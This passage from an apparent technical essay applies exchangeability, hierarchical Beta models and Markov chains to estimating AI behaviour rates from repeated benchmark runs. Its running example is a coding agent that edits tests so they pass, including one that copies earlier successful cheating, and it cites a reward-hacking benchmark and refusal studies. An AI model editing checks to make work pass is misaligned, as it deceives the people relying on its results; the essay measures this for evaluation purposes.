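With a hundred prompts, $F$ is a joint distribution over a hundred rates, which is too complicated to specify directly. A second judgement of symmetry makes the problem manageable. Suppose the tester knows nothing that distinguishes one prompt from another, so renumbering them would not change the tester's beliefs. The rates $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ are then exchangeable. If the list of prompts could continue indefinitely, de Finetti's theorem applies to the rates as it did to the runs, so the rates are i.i.d. given some unknown distribution $G$.

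The result is a hierarchical model, in which each prompt has a rate drawn from $G$ and each run on that prompt produces an edit with that probability. Fortini and Petrone derive this model from the judgements that runs are exchangeable within each experiment and that the experiments are exchangeable. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen propose a hierarchical model for benchmarks that collect several answers to each prompt.

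A common choice for $G$ is a Beta distribution, described here by its mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, so that $a = \kappa\mu$ and $b = \kappa(1-\mu)$. A large $\kappa$ packs the prompts' rates closely around $\mu$. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the rates move out to the ends of the scale, so that the agent either always or never edits the tests on a given prompt. The covariance between two runs on the same prompt is the variance of $\theta_j$, which for this distribution is $\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)$. A single run has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$. The correlation between two runs on one prompt is therefore

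$$\rho = \frac{1}{\kappa+1}$$

and it measures how far the prompt determines the behaviour, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

If $\mu$ and $\kappa$ were known, the forecast for a prompt with $k_j$ edits in $n_j$ runs would be

$$\frac{\kappa\mu + k_j}{\kappa + n_j}$$

which is the Beta forecast again, with the other prompts supplying the earlier record. Suppose that the agent has completed five clean runs on each of 101 prompts, that $\kappa = 1$, and that the tester has a uniform prior on $\mu$. The chance of an edit on the next run of any one of these prompts is then about 1 in 1,400, instead of the 1/7 that comes from considering each prompt alone.

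Borrowing data from other prompts can also hide an unusual prompt. Suppose the estimates from the other prompts are $\mu = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 9$, and the agent edits the tests in two of five runs on a new prompt. The hierarchical forecast for that prompt is 2.09/14, or 15%, while a separate uniform prior gives 3/7, or 43%. If the new prompt differs from the rest in a way the tester has overlooked, 15% is too low. The remedy is to look for a reason why this prompt is different and, if there is one, stop treating it as exchangeable with the others.

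Fortini and Petrone illustrate this point with clinical trials in several hospitals. If every hospital gives the same treatment, the hospitals' names carry no information and their success rates are exchangeable. If the hospitals give different doses, the rates aren't exchangeable, and the prior should make them similar when the doses are close. Similarly, success rates on coding tasks aren't exchangeable for a tester who knows which tasks are ambiguous. The tester could fit one $G$ for ambiguous tasks and another for precise tasks, and link the two distributions.

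### A hundred clean runs, arranged two ways

Suppose the tester can do 100 clean runs and wants to forecast what the agent will do on a prompt it hasn't seen. They could run 10 prompts 10 times each, or 100 prompts once each.

If all prompts share one $\theta$, the arrangement makes no difference. With a uniform prior on $\theta$, the rule of succession gives a 1/102 chance of an edit on the next run after 100 clean runs in either arrangement. If instead each prompt fully determines the behaviour, the last nine runs on a prompt repeat the first, so the tester learns about only 10 prompts from ten runs on each. With a uniform prior on the share of prompts that produce an edit, the chance of an edit on a new prompt is then 1/12, compared with 1/102 after running 100 prompts once each.

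The next table adds two intermediate cases, using the Beta form of $G$ with a known $\kappa$ and a uniform prior on $\mu$.

| Correlation between runs on one prompt | New prompt, after 10 prompts run 10 times | Old prompt, after 10 prompts run 10 times | New prompt, after 100 prompts run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all prompts share one rate) | 1/102 | 1/102 | 1/102 |
| 0.1 | about 1/71 | about 1/150 | 1/102 |
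| 0.5 | about 1/30 | about 1/330 | 1/102 |
| 1 (the prompt determines the result) | 1/12 | 0 | 1/102 |

As the correlation grows, the same 100 clean runs become stronger evidence about the ten prompts the tester used and weaker evidence about others. The last column doesn't change because a single run on a fresh prompt has an average chance $\mu$ of containing an edit, however widely the prompts differ.

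A tester who doesn't know how strongly runs of the same prompt are correlated might give even odds to two extremes, that all runs share one failure rate or that the prompt determines the result. Under the uniform prior, a clean record from 10 prompts run 10 times each has probability 1/101 in the first case and 1/11 in the second, where the 100 runs amount to only ten trials. The record therefore favours the second hypothesis by about 9 to 1, and the combined probability of failure on a new prompt is about 1/13. A tester who had expected low failure rates would learn less about the correlation, because a clean record would have been likely under either hypothesis.

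Using each prompt once is the safer plan for forecasting new prompts, but it can't show how much prompts differ. Single runs would look the same whether every prompt led to an edit 5% of the time or one prompt in twenty always did and the rest never did. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of reward hacking on machine-learning tasks, follows this plan in part, giving the agent ten independently generated variants of the task for each combination of task family, dataset size and instructions. Gray Swan runs each variant five times, which covers fewer variants for the same number of runs but makes it possible to compare runs on the same prompt.

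Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach a similar conclusion about how to divide a fixed number of runs. The variance of an average score is the variance between questions divided by the number of questions, plus the variance within questions divided by the total number of runs. If the total number of runs is fixed, only the first term can change, so using more questions always lowers the variance. In their example, the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, and asking 100 questions 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking 10 questions 40 times each.

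### How much do prompts differ in practice?

A simple way to compare the two extremes is to run each prompt several times and count how often all the runs agree. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to deflect 80 claims with rhetorical fallacies, such as attacking the person who made the claim. Kanke used 15 prompt templates and ran each combination of model, claim and template, called a cell, five times at temperature 1.0. The behaviour scored here is refusal.

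GPT-5.5 refused 52.8% of the time overall, and its five runs agreed in 92.5% of cells, with no refusals in 44.1% and five refusals in 48.4%. If every run had independently had the same 52.8% chance of refusal, all five would have agreed in about 6% of cells. Two runs from the same cell differed only about 3% of the time, compared with about half the time for two runs drawn from the whole set. The correlation $\rho$ is therefore about 0.93, close to 1, the value at which the prompt determines the result.

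Agreement between runs can be much weaker evidence than this. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted all five times in 98.4% of cells, a higher rate of agreement than GPT-5.5's. But it refused only 0.3% of requests overall, and a single shared refusal rate of 0.3% would also produce five acceptances in about 98.5% of cells. Its results are consistent with all prompts sharing one $\theta$, but they hardly test that hypothesis, because differences between prompts are hard to detect when refusals are this rare. The same problem arises for the coding agent with a clean record.

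Kanke also found that refusal depended far more on the template than on the claim. GPT-5.5 never refused when the template presented the request as a debate coach's example for students, and always refused when the template named a fallacy and mentioned a political campaign. Averaged over models and templates, refusal rates ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3% across the 80 claims. A tester who knew this might reasonably treat claims under the same template as exchangeable, but would not treat all 1,200 combinations of claim and template that way, because the templates are of different kinds.

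*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found less agreement with a smaller model. Llama 3.1 8B faced 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. It made the same decision all 20 times on 68% of the prompts and changed at least once on the other 32%. It refused 83.1% of requests overall, so if every prompt had that same chance of refusal, it would have refused only about 2.5% of them all 20 times. Prompts clearly differ here too, but chance may play some part in the decisions on about a third of them. The runs were not strict repetitions because the temperature varied, which probably contributed to the changes of decision. With a different judge model, the share of prompts on which the decision changed was 27.3%.

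Stable averages are weak evidence that individual prompts are alike. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected refusals from 13 models on an alternative set of 262 prompts, and the overall patterns barely changed. Switching sets changed the results about as much as repeating the prompts that the sets shared. That supports treating the two sets as exchangeable samples, but individual prompts could still have refusal rates near 0 or near 1, since averaging over hundreds of prompts would hide those differences.

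For a prompt-by-prompt view, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, since revised, gave every prompt its own $\theta$ with its own Beta prior. They ran four benchmarks at a temperature of 1:

| Benchmark | What counted as a 1 | What the posterior indicated |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, 100 harmful requests | GPT-4o mini refused | Nearly all prompts behaved alike, most with refusal rates above 95% |
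| MT-Bench, 80 prompts | A judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answer to GPT-4.1 nano's | Preferred about half the time on average, but more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts |
| GAIA, 27 web-search questions | GPT-5.4 nano answered correctly | Average of 54%, with most likely 6 questions above 90% |
| ALFWorld, 15 simulated household tasks | GPT-5.4 mini completed the task | 90% probability that even the hardest task succeeds at least 3% of the time |

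On MT-Bench, the posteriors for individual prompts indicate that judges reliably prefer GPT-4o mini on 23 prompts and GPT-4.1 nano on about 20 others. Averaging over the prompts hides these differences and makes the two models look interchangeable. JailbreakBench comes closest to having one rate shared by all prompts, but there is a 0.9 probability that GPT-4o mini refuses at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. A tester who had sampled ten of the hundred prompts would probably have missed that request.

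Kher and colleagues also used these posteriors to choose which prompt to run next, favouring prompts whose rates were still uncertain relative to a threshold. On the two agent benchmarks, GAIA and ALFWorld, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average than giving every prompt the same number. On JailbreakBench it saved almost no runs at a threshold of 95%, because nearly all the prompts had similar rates close to that threshold.

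Their priors treat the prompts as independent, which they name as a limitation, and they suggest a hierarchical model as a next step. Independence implies a strong belief about the whole benchmark, even though it can seem cautious. With 100 prompts and a separate uniform prior on each, the tester is 95% sure before the first run that the average rate lies between about 44% and 56%. The forecast for a new prompt also stays at 1/2 whatever happens on the others.

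Mustahsan and colleagues estimated the correlation itself, which other sciences usually call the intraclass correlation. They ran most models 64 times per question. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several documents, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 with search on easier ones. These values fall around the third row of the table of clean runs, where the forecast for a new prompt was about 1/30.

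They treat a low correlation mainly as a sign of an inconsistent agent, but note that it can also mean the questions don't vary enough in difficulty. The second possibility matters for safety tests. An agent that refuses each harmful prompt 99% of the time is very consistent, yet its correlation is zero because all the prompts share one refusal rate.

Neither extreme fits all behaviours. The prompt almost determined whether GPT-5.5 refused, while answers to research questions fell between the extremes. These correlations may not hold for test editing, so a tester of the coding agent would need to repeat at least some of the prompts to estimate the correlation for that behaviour.

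### Overdispersion

If runs on the same prompt are correlated, totals vary more than i.i.d. runs would allow. Statisticians call the excess overdispersion. For $n$ prompts with $T$ runs each, the variance of the total number of edits is

$$nT\mu(1-\mu)\,[1 + (T-1)\rho]$$

The factor in square brackets is how many times larger the variance is than it would be for i.i.d. runs. With 10 prompts, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so an interval for the average rate over all such prompts should be about √5.5 ≈ 2.3 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

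Ignoring the correlation between repeated ratings can make intervals far too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studied repeated ratings of the same items by language models acting as judges. On one dataset, a statistical model that assumed independent ratings gave intervals about twelve times narrower than a Beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary from item to item. In all 42 settings, the independence model's interval for the rate at which judges wrongly accept an answer missed the value computed from human labels. The Beta-binomial model did much better but also missed in some settings.

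Prompts that differ in difficulty explain part of the overdispersion in benchmark scores. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, tested whether they explain all of it. They started from the Rasch model, standard in educational testing, in which the log-odds of success depend on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They then let the success rate scatter around that prediction, with a single concentration parameter $\kappa$ controlling the amount of scatter. Allowing for this scatter markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents using software tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters when deciding whether one agent is really better than another.

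*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a different setting. Ten small models searched for 95 known security flaws in real software. Each model made four passes per flaw with a generated briefing about the code and four without. Of the combinations of model, flaw and condition that succeeded at least once, 62% also failed at least once in the four passes, so the prompt didn't determine the result. Still, allowing for correlation between passes improved the statistical model's estimated predictive score by 155 points, with a standard error of about 21. In the paper's formula, a smaller $\kappa$ means that repeated passes agree more than independent draws would, although the paper's text describes it the other way round.

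The leftover scatter has at least two possible explanations. A model may be better or worse at a particular task than its general ability and the task's general difficulty predict, so each model-task pair has its own rate. Or the runs in a batch may share some passing condition, such as a failing server or an outdated web page. If the tester repeated the batch next week, the correlation would persist in the first case but not in the second, where treating all the runs as one exchangeable series would be a mistake. Fitting $\kappa$ to a single batch can't distinguish the two explanations.

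Benchmarks that run several models on the same prompts produce a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. The tester may judge that the probability of the whole grid stays the same if someone reorders the rows or, separately, the columns. This is row and column exchangeability, and David Aldous and D. N. Hoover worked out its representation around 1980. In an infinite grid of this sort, the entry for model $i$ and prompt $j$ can be written as

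$$X_{ij} = f(\alpha, \xi_i, \eta_j, \lambda_{ij})$$

where the four inputs are independent random numbers: one for the whole grid, one for the model, one for the prompt and one for the pair. With repeated runs, the same form applies to the rate $\theta_{ij}$ in each cell. The Rasch model uses only the terms for the model and the prompt, and Buran and Čadek's extra scatter makes room for the term that belongs to the pair. The symmetry is usually easier to accept for prompts than for models. A tester who knows that two rows are successive versions of the same model would expect them to resemble each other more than either resembles a rival's, and so would not be willing to reorder the rows freely.

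## Do the results describe the tests that were run or all tests like them?

De Finetti's theorem and its extensions to many prompts assume infinitely many trials, but every real benchmark is finite. A set of 100 repair tasks may contain every task its user cares about, or it may represent thousands that nobody has written yet. The same score supports a stronger claim about the 100 tasks than about the thousands.

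### Where the theorem fails

The theorem fails for two runs of which exactly one is certain to contain an edit, the exchangeable pair that no third run could join. Drawing both balls from an urn with one 0 and one 1 gives the same probabilities: 1/2 each for 01 and 10, and zero for 00 and 11. If the draws were a mixture of i.i.d. trials with mixing distribution $F$, then

$$P(11) = \int_0^1 \theta^2\,dF(\theta) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P(00) = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,dF(\theta) = 0$$

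The first equation holds only if $F$ puts all its weight on $\theta = 0$, and the second only if $F$ puts all its weight on $\theta = 1$, so no distribution satisfies both. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) credits the example to Persi Diaconis, who published it in 1977.

Testers meet exchangeable series that can't be extended when they know a total in advance. Suppose a colleague has run the coding agent ten times and says that three of the runs contain an edit, but not which three. For a tester who hasn't yet read the transcripts, the ten runs are exchangeable. The first has a 3/10 chance of containing an edit. If it does, the chance for the second falls to 2/9. In an endless exchangeable series, finding an edit in one run can never lower the chance of an edit in the next. The correlation between any two of the ten runs is −1/9, the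 lowest value possible for ten exchangeable trials. The series can't include an eleventh run, because the colleague's total doesn't cover it.

Kerns and Székely showed that every finite exchangeable series is a mixture of i.i.d. trials if some weights may be negative. *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws Are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (Leonetti, 2016) extends their theorem to partially exchangeable series. For the two-ball urn, the formula works with a weight of 2 on $\theta = 1/2$ and −1/2 on each of 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the probability of 11 is $2\cdot\tfrac14 - \tfrac12 = 0$. But a degree of belief can't be negative, so these weights can't serve as a prior.

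Leonetti also gives conditions under which ordinary weights are enough. Let $x_i$ be the probability of a particular record with $i$ 0s and the rest 1s. An ordinary mixture requires

$$x_i^2 \le x_{i-1}\,x_{i+1}$$

for every $i$ between the two ends. For two or three trials this condition is also sufficient, while longer series need a more elaborate check. The two-ball urn fails, since 1/4 is greater than 0.

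### How much longer the series must be

Fortunately, a tester doesn't need an endless series to come close to a mixture. Diaconis and David Freedman worked out how close in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose that $k$ trials are the start of an exchangeable series of $n$, and that each trial has $c$ possible results. Then the distance between the distribution of the $k$ trials and the nearest mixture of i.i.d. trials is at most

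$$\frac{2ck}{n}$$

The distance here is twice the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Some authors leave out the factor of two.

If 100 runs of the coding agent could be the start of an exchangeable series of 10,000, and each run has two possible scores, the bound is $2\cdot 2\cdot 100/10{,}000 = 0.04$. Using a mixture therefore changes the probability of any event in the 100 runs, such as no failures, by at most 0.02.

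The true error is often smaller. If the tester knew that exactly 100 of the 10,000 runs contained an edit, the chance that the first 100 were all clean would be 36.4%. For i.i.d. runs with a 1% rate, the chance would be 36.6%. Gavalakis and colleagues review newer bounds based on relative entropy, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. One of them, converted back to the older distance, lowers the maximum error in this example from 0.02 to 0.005.

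The bound becomes useless when the tester has already seen much of the series. At $k = n/2$ it reaches 2 for 0/1 scores, the largest possible distance. More detailed results also need a longer series. If the tester records whole transcripts, $c$ is practically unlimited, and Diaconis and Freedman's bound becomes $k(k-1)/n$. To keep the error for 100 transcripts below 0.02, the series would need about 250,000 runs, compared with 10,000 for 0/1 scores.

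### Extendibility is a judgement about future trials

A tester who considers 100 runs extendible to 10,000 judges that 9,900 further runs would belong to the same series. This judgment is usually easy to accept for one prompt and a fixed model, because anyone with access can start another run under the same conditions. The model's eventual retirement by its developer matters little, as long as the series could have gone on long enough.

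Extending a list of prompts is harder, because the next prompt doesn't exist until somebody writes it. A benchmark's design can also rule out an extension. Suppose an author includes exactly 50 ambiguous tasks and 50 precise ones, then shuffles them. For a tester who knows this design but can't see the labels, the tasks are exchangeable, but each ambiguous task makes the next one slightly less likely to be ambiguous. If ambiguity were all that affected the agent's behaviour, test edits would also be slightly negatively correlated across tasks, so the 100 tasks couldn't be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence.

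*Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) compares exchangeability with the stronger assumption that trials are i.i.d. with some unknown distribution. For endless series the two assumptions are practically equivalent, in that a statistical test that rejects one at a given significance level also rejects the other. For a series of fixed length they can differ greatly. Suppose that 1,000 runs contain exactly 500 edits. Under exchangeability this count can be certain, as it would be if someone had randomly shuffled 500 1s and 500 0s. If the runs are i.i.d., its probability is at most 2.52%, whatever the edit rate. The same limit applies to a mixture of i.i.d. series, because the mixture's probability is an average of theirs.

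The gap grows when trials have many possible results. If a tester shuffles seven different tasks and runs each one once, all seven runs are certain to use different tasks. Seven i.i.d. draws from the same tasks would all differ with probability $7!/7^7$, or about 0.6%.

Vovk remarks that exchangeability is easy to achieve in practice, because anyone can shuffle the data, but that the shuffled data may be very far from i.i.d. A tester can make the results of any benchmark exchangeable by shuffling them, however oddly its author chose the questions, but shuffling doesn't add questions from outside the benchmark.

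Andrei Kolmogorov objected to using infinite sequences in applied probability because nobody ever observes one. Vovk finds it hard to disagree, but still sees a use for de Finetti's theorem when trials arrive one at a time and nobody has fixed their number. The series is then potentially infinite, and the theorem applies if the forecaster judges all the potential trials exchangeable. This is closer to the situation of a tester who can always run the agent again than to that of one who has just finished a fixed list of questions.

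### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without specifying which questions it covers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two meanings in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

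If prompt $j$ has rate $\theta_j$, the benchmark rate is the average of $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$. The generalized rate is the mean of the distribution from which the prompts' rates are drawn in the hierarchical model. When each prompt is run $T$ times, the average score can estimate either rate. Its error as an estimate of the generalized rate has variance $B/n + W/(nT)$, the formula Mustahsan and colleagues give for an average score, where $B$ is the variance between prompts and $W$ is the variance within them. Its error as an estimate of the benchmark rate has variance $W/(nT)$, because the prompts are fixed.

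Suppose the coding agent edits the tests in 10% of runs, averaged over 100 prompts, and the correlation between runs on the same prompt is 0.5, so $B$ and $W$ are both 0.045. The approximate 95% margins are then as follows.

| Runs of each prompt | Margin for these 100 prompts | Margin for all prompts like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 points | ±5.9 points |
| 5 | ±1.9 points | ±4.6 points |
| 50 | ±0.6 points | ±4.2 points |

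After 5,000 runs the tester knows the rate on the 100 prompts quite precisely, and knows little more about other prompts than after 500.

Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which announced their report, shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could correctly conclude that one model is better at these questions without having good evidence that it is better at similar ones.

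A common way to calculate the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. The standard deviation includes differences in difficulty between questions, which cause no error when the questions are fixed.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which include the Rasch model. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but assume more about the data. They also separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. On two tasks from a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of AI models averaged about 83%. One task consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. The AI models were more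 consistent on individual table questions, but their results varied more from one table question to another. Repeating questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, while a forecast for new table problems depends more on having many different questions.

The wider population is also hard to define. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. An evaluator who defined the population as "questions that experts find hard" might group together questions that have little in common for a language model. The evaluator would then have little reason to treat new questions with that label as exchangeable with the old ones.

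### Two sources of error in one benchmark

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, measure how much the choice between the two populations matters on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 test questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Their method splits the difference between a score $S$ and its expected value into two parts:

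$$S - E(S) = \underbrace{S - E(S \mid \theta)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{E(S \mid \theta) - E(S)}_{\text{latent}}$$

If $S$ is the share of runs in which the coding agent edits the tests, then $E(S \mid \theta) = \theta$. The sampling part is the gap between the observed share and the long-run rate $\theta$, and it shrinks as the runs accumulate. The latent part is the gap between $\theta$ and the tester's prior expectation of it, and its size doesn't depend on the number of runs. In one illustration with 2,000 trials and a Beta prior with $a = b = 50$, the sampling part has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points and the latent part about 5.

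On MMLU, each question counts as one trial. Lin and colleagues took the answer to which the language model gave the highest probability, so the results don't depend on random token sampling. The uncertainty comes from which questions and subjects are in the benchmark. They sorted the subjects into four fixed domains, such as humanities and social science, and treated the subjects within each domain as part of an infinite exchangeable sequence. This gives a hierarchical model with subjects in place of prompts and a Beta distribution fitted to each domain.

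The scores come from six fairly small models and are averages over subjects, with each subject weighted equally. The first margin in the table treats all 14,042 answers as independent. The second allows for differences between subjects within each domain.

| Model | Average over subjects | Lowest and highest subject | 95% margin, independent answers | 95% margin, subjects differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
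| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.53% | 24.6% to 64.6% | ±0.82 points | ±3.29 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.61% | 22.1% to 81.2% | ±0.83 points | ±4.79 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.54% | 26.5% to 87.2% | ±0.82 points | ±5.20 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.27% | 33.6% to 82.9% | ±0.82 points | ±4.01 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.54% | 39.0% to 95.3% | ±0.75 points | ±5.26 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.44% | 45.0% to 93.8% | ±0.72 points | ±4.70 points |

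For Gemma 2 9B, the margin grows sevenfold, from 0.75 to 5.26 points. Part of this growth comes from the method, because the smaller figure is an ordinary normal approximation and the larger one comes from a more conservative bound. The model's accuracies in the 57 subjects have a standard deviation of 15.52 points, so a normal approximation with subjects as the units gives a margin of roughly $1.96 \times 15.52/\sqrt{57} \approx 4.0$ points, which is still more than five times 0.75.

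The differences between subjects reflect more than noise from small sets of questions. Lin and colleagues repeatedly split each subject's questions into two random halves and compared each model's accuracy on them. Across the six models and four domains, the average correlation between the halves ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, so a model that did well on one half of a subject's questions usually did well on the other.

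### Why the latent part cancels

Now suppose a tester wants only the score on the full benchmark, but can't afford to run every question. The tester picks $n$ of the $N$ questions at random and uses the average on those, $\bar X_n$, to estimate the average on all of them, $\bar X_N$. Given the latent parameter, every question has the same expected score $\theta$, so

$$E(\bar X_n - \bar X_N \mid \theta) = \theta - \theta = 0$$

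If the model is better than expected, both averages are higher by the same amount. The tester's uncertainty about $\theta$ therefore adds nothing to the expected gap between them. The same is true of any weighted sum of the results whose weights add up to zero. The gap is one such sum, in which each question in the subset has weight $1/n - 1/N$ and each of the others has weight $-1/N$.

Only the sampling part remains. Lin and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 95%, the two averages differ by no more than

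$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{2nN}\,\ln 40}$$

For 5,000 of the 14,042 questions (about 36%), this is 1.54 percentage points. For 1,000 questions it is 4.14 points, and for all 14,042 it is zero. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so a tester can use it to plan an evaluation before seeing any results. It is also conservative, since the 95% error with random subsets of 5,000 was at most 1.11 points for any of the six models. These figures are for the average over all questions, which gives larger subjects more weight, whereas the margins in the table are for the average over subjects.

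The tester has to choose the subset at random before running the model. The first 5,000 questions in a file sorted by subject would leave out whole subjects.

The method also works for the difference between two models that answer the same questions. Each question then contributes −1, 0 or 1. This doubles the range and therefore the guaranteed margin, which becomes about 3.1 points for 5,000 questions. The guarantee applies only to the gap on the full benchmark, so the gap in other subjects could differ.

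The estimate for the full benchmark hardly depends on whether the list of questions could be extended. Lin and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Rina Foygel Barber, which requires only that the $N$ results be exchangeable. Random selection makes them exchangeable. For a benchmark the size of MMLU, dropping the assumption that the series is endless widens the margin by about 0.03%.

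The 57 subjects are not a random sample of all subjects, so applying the wider margins to other subjects requires the judgement that those subjects belong to the same series. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one finite benchmark can't prove this. They also note that their domains are coarse, with college biology and college mathematics in the same one, and that the margins leave out the uncertainty in the fitted Beta distributions. As with prompts, adding subjects would narrow the margins far more than adding questions in the same 57.

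## What if one trial affects the next?

A benchmark usually puts each question to the model in a fresh conversation, so one answer can't influence the next. But agents in everyday use often handle several requests in one conversation or keep notes from one job to another, so an early result can change a later one. Someone testing such an agent may care about the order of the results, which is irrelevant under exchangeability.

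### When order carries information

Suppose the tester gives the coding agent ten repair tasks in a row in one conversation. Everything the agent did on the first task stays in the model's input for the later ones. If the agent edits the tests on task 4 and they then pass, the input for each remaining task includes an example of successful cheating. The record 0001111111 may then be far more probable than 1111111000, although both contain seven edits. An agent's notes can have the same effect across conversations.

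Order matters most within a run. A tester could score each step instead of the whole run, recording a 1 when the step changes the test files. An agent normally reads the task and runs the tests before it edits anything, and it may change the test files only after several honest attempts to fix the code have failed. Few testers would therefore consider a change to the test files as probable on the first step as on the fortieth.

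Trials can influence one another and still be exchangeable, as in Pólya's urn. Suppose an agent's memory made edits more likely after each edit and less likely after each clean run, in exactly the urn's proportions. Its records would have the same probabilities as those of an agent with a fixed but unknown edit rate, so a tester could not tell from a single series which agent produced it. A real agent would match those proportions only by coincidence, so a tester who knows that the runs influence one another should expect order to matter.

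### Counting transitions

Markov exchangeability is a weaker symmetry that depends on only part of the order of the results. Here a state is a single result, 0 or 1, and a transition is a step from one result to the next. A series is Markov exchangeable for a tester who gives equal probability to any two records with the same first state and the same number of each kind of transition. The records 00101 and 01001 both start at 0 and contain one transition from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, so such a tester must consider them equally probable. The record 00011 also has two 1s, but they are adjacent, which changes the transition counts, so its probability can differ.

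Every exchangeable series is Markov exchangeable, because the first state and the transition counts determine how many 1s the record contains. The converse is false, and the difference can greatly affect forecasts. For example, the ten-run records 0000011111 and 0101010101 each contain five edits. Under exchangeability with a uniform prior, the rule of succession therefore gives a probability of 6/12 = 1/2 for an edit on run 11 after either one. Most people would instead predict another edit after the first record and a clean run after the second.

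To use the order, the tester can keep two separate rates, one for runs that follow a clean run and one for runs that follow an edit. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of transitions from $i$ to $j$. With an independent uniform prior on each rate, the forecast after a run with result $i$ is the rule of succession applied only to earlier runs that followed the same result:

$$P(\text{next} = 1 \mid \text{last} = i) = \frac{n_{i1}+1}{n_{i0}+n_{i1}+2}$$

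| Record | After a 0, how often came 0 and 1 | After a 1, how often came 0 and 1 | Next is 1, exchangeable | Next is 1, Markov exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000011111 | 4 and 1 | 0 and 4 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 0101010101 | 0 and 5 | 4 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 0011010011 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The third record has no obvious pattern, and there the two forecasts agree.

Fortini and Petrone describe an urn scheme that produces these numbers. Each state has its own Pólya urn, which here starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1, and the latest result determines which urn to draw from next. After 0000011111, the urn for state 1 contains five balls marked 1 and one marked 0, so the probability of another 1 is 5/6.

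The two rates need not be independent. A tester who expects the agent to behave much the same after an edit as after a clean run could use a prior that makes the rates similar, as with two similar prompts. Results after clean runs would then also affect the forecast after an edit. A corollary in *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (Fortini and Petrone, 2014) covers recurrent series, which are certain to keep returning to their starting state. It shows that the rates are independent if and only if the forecast depends only on the present state and the earlier transitions out of it.

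An agent's next result may also depend on more than its latest run. The tester can then treat the last $k$ results as one state and require Markov exchangeability of these overlapping blocks. With $k=2$ there are four states (00, 01, 10 and 11) and four rates to estimate. With $k=10$ there are 1,024 of each, and most states would still have no data after a few hundred runs.

### Mixtures of Markov chains

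In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and stay the same throughout. A chain with two states needs two numbers, the probability $\theta_0$ of an edit after a clean run and the probability $\theta_1$ of an edit after an edit. If they are equal, the runs are i.i.d.

Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem. A recurrent process is Markov exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. For the coding agent, the probability of a record given its first result is then

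$$\int \theta_0^{n_{01}}(1-\theta_0)^{n_{00}}\;\theta_1^{n_{11}}(1-\theta_1)^{n_{10}}\;dF(\theta_0,\theta_1)$$

where $F$ again serves as the prior. A tester who judges only that transition counts matter, and that the process keeps returning to its start, is therefore committed to forecasting as if a fixed pair of rates governed the runs. Those rates are the limits of observable frequencies, such as the share of edits that another edit follows.

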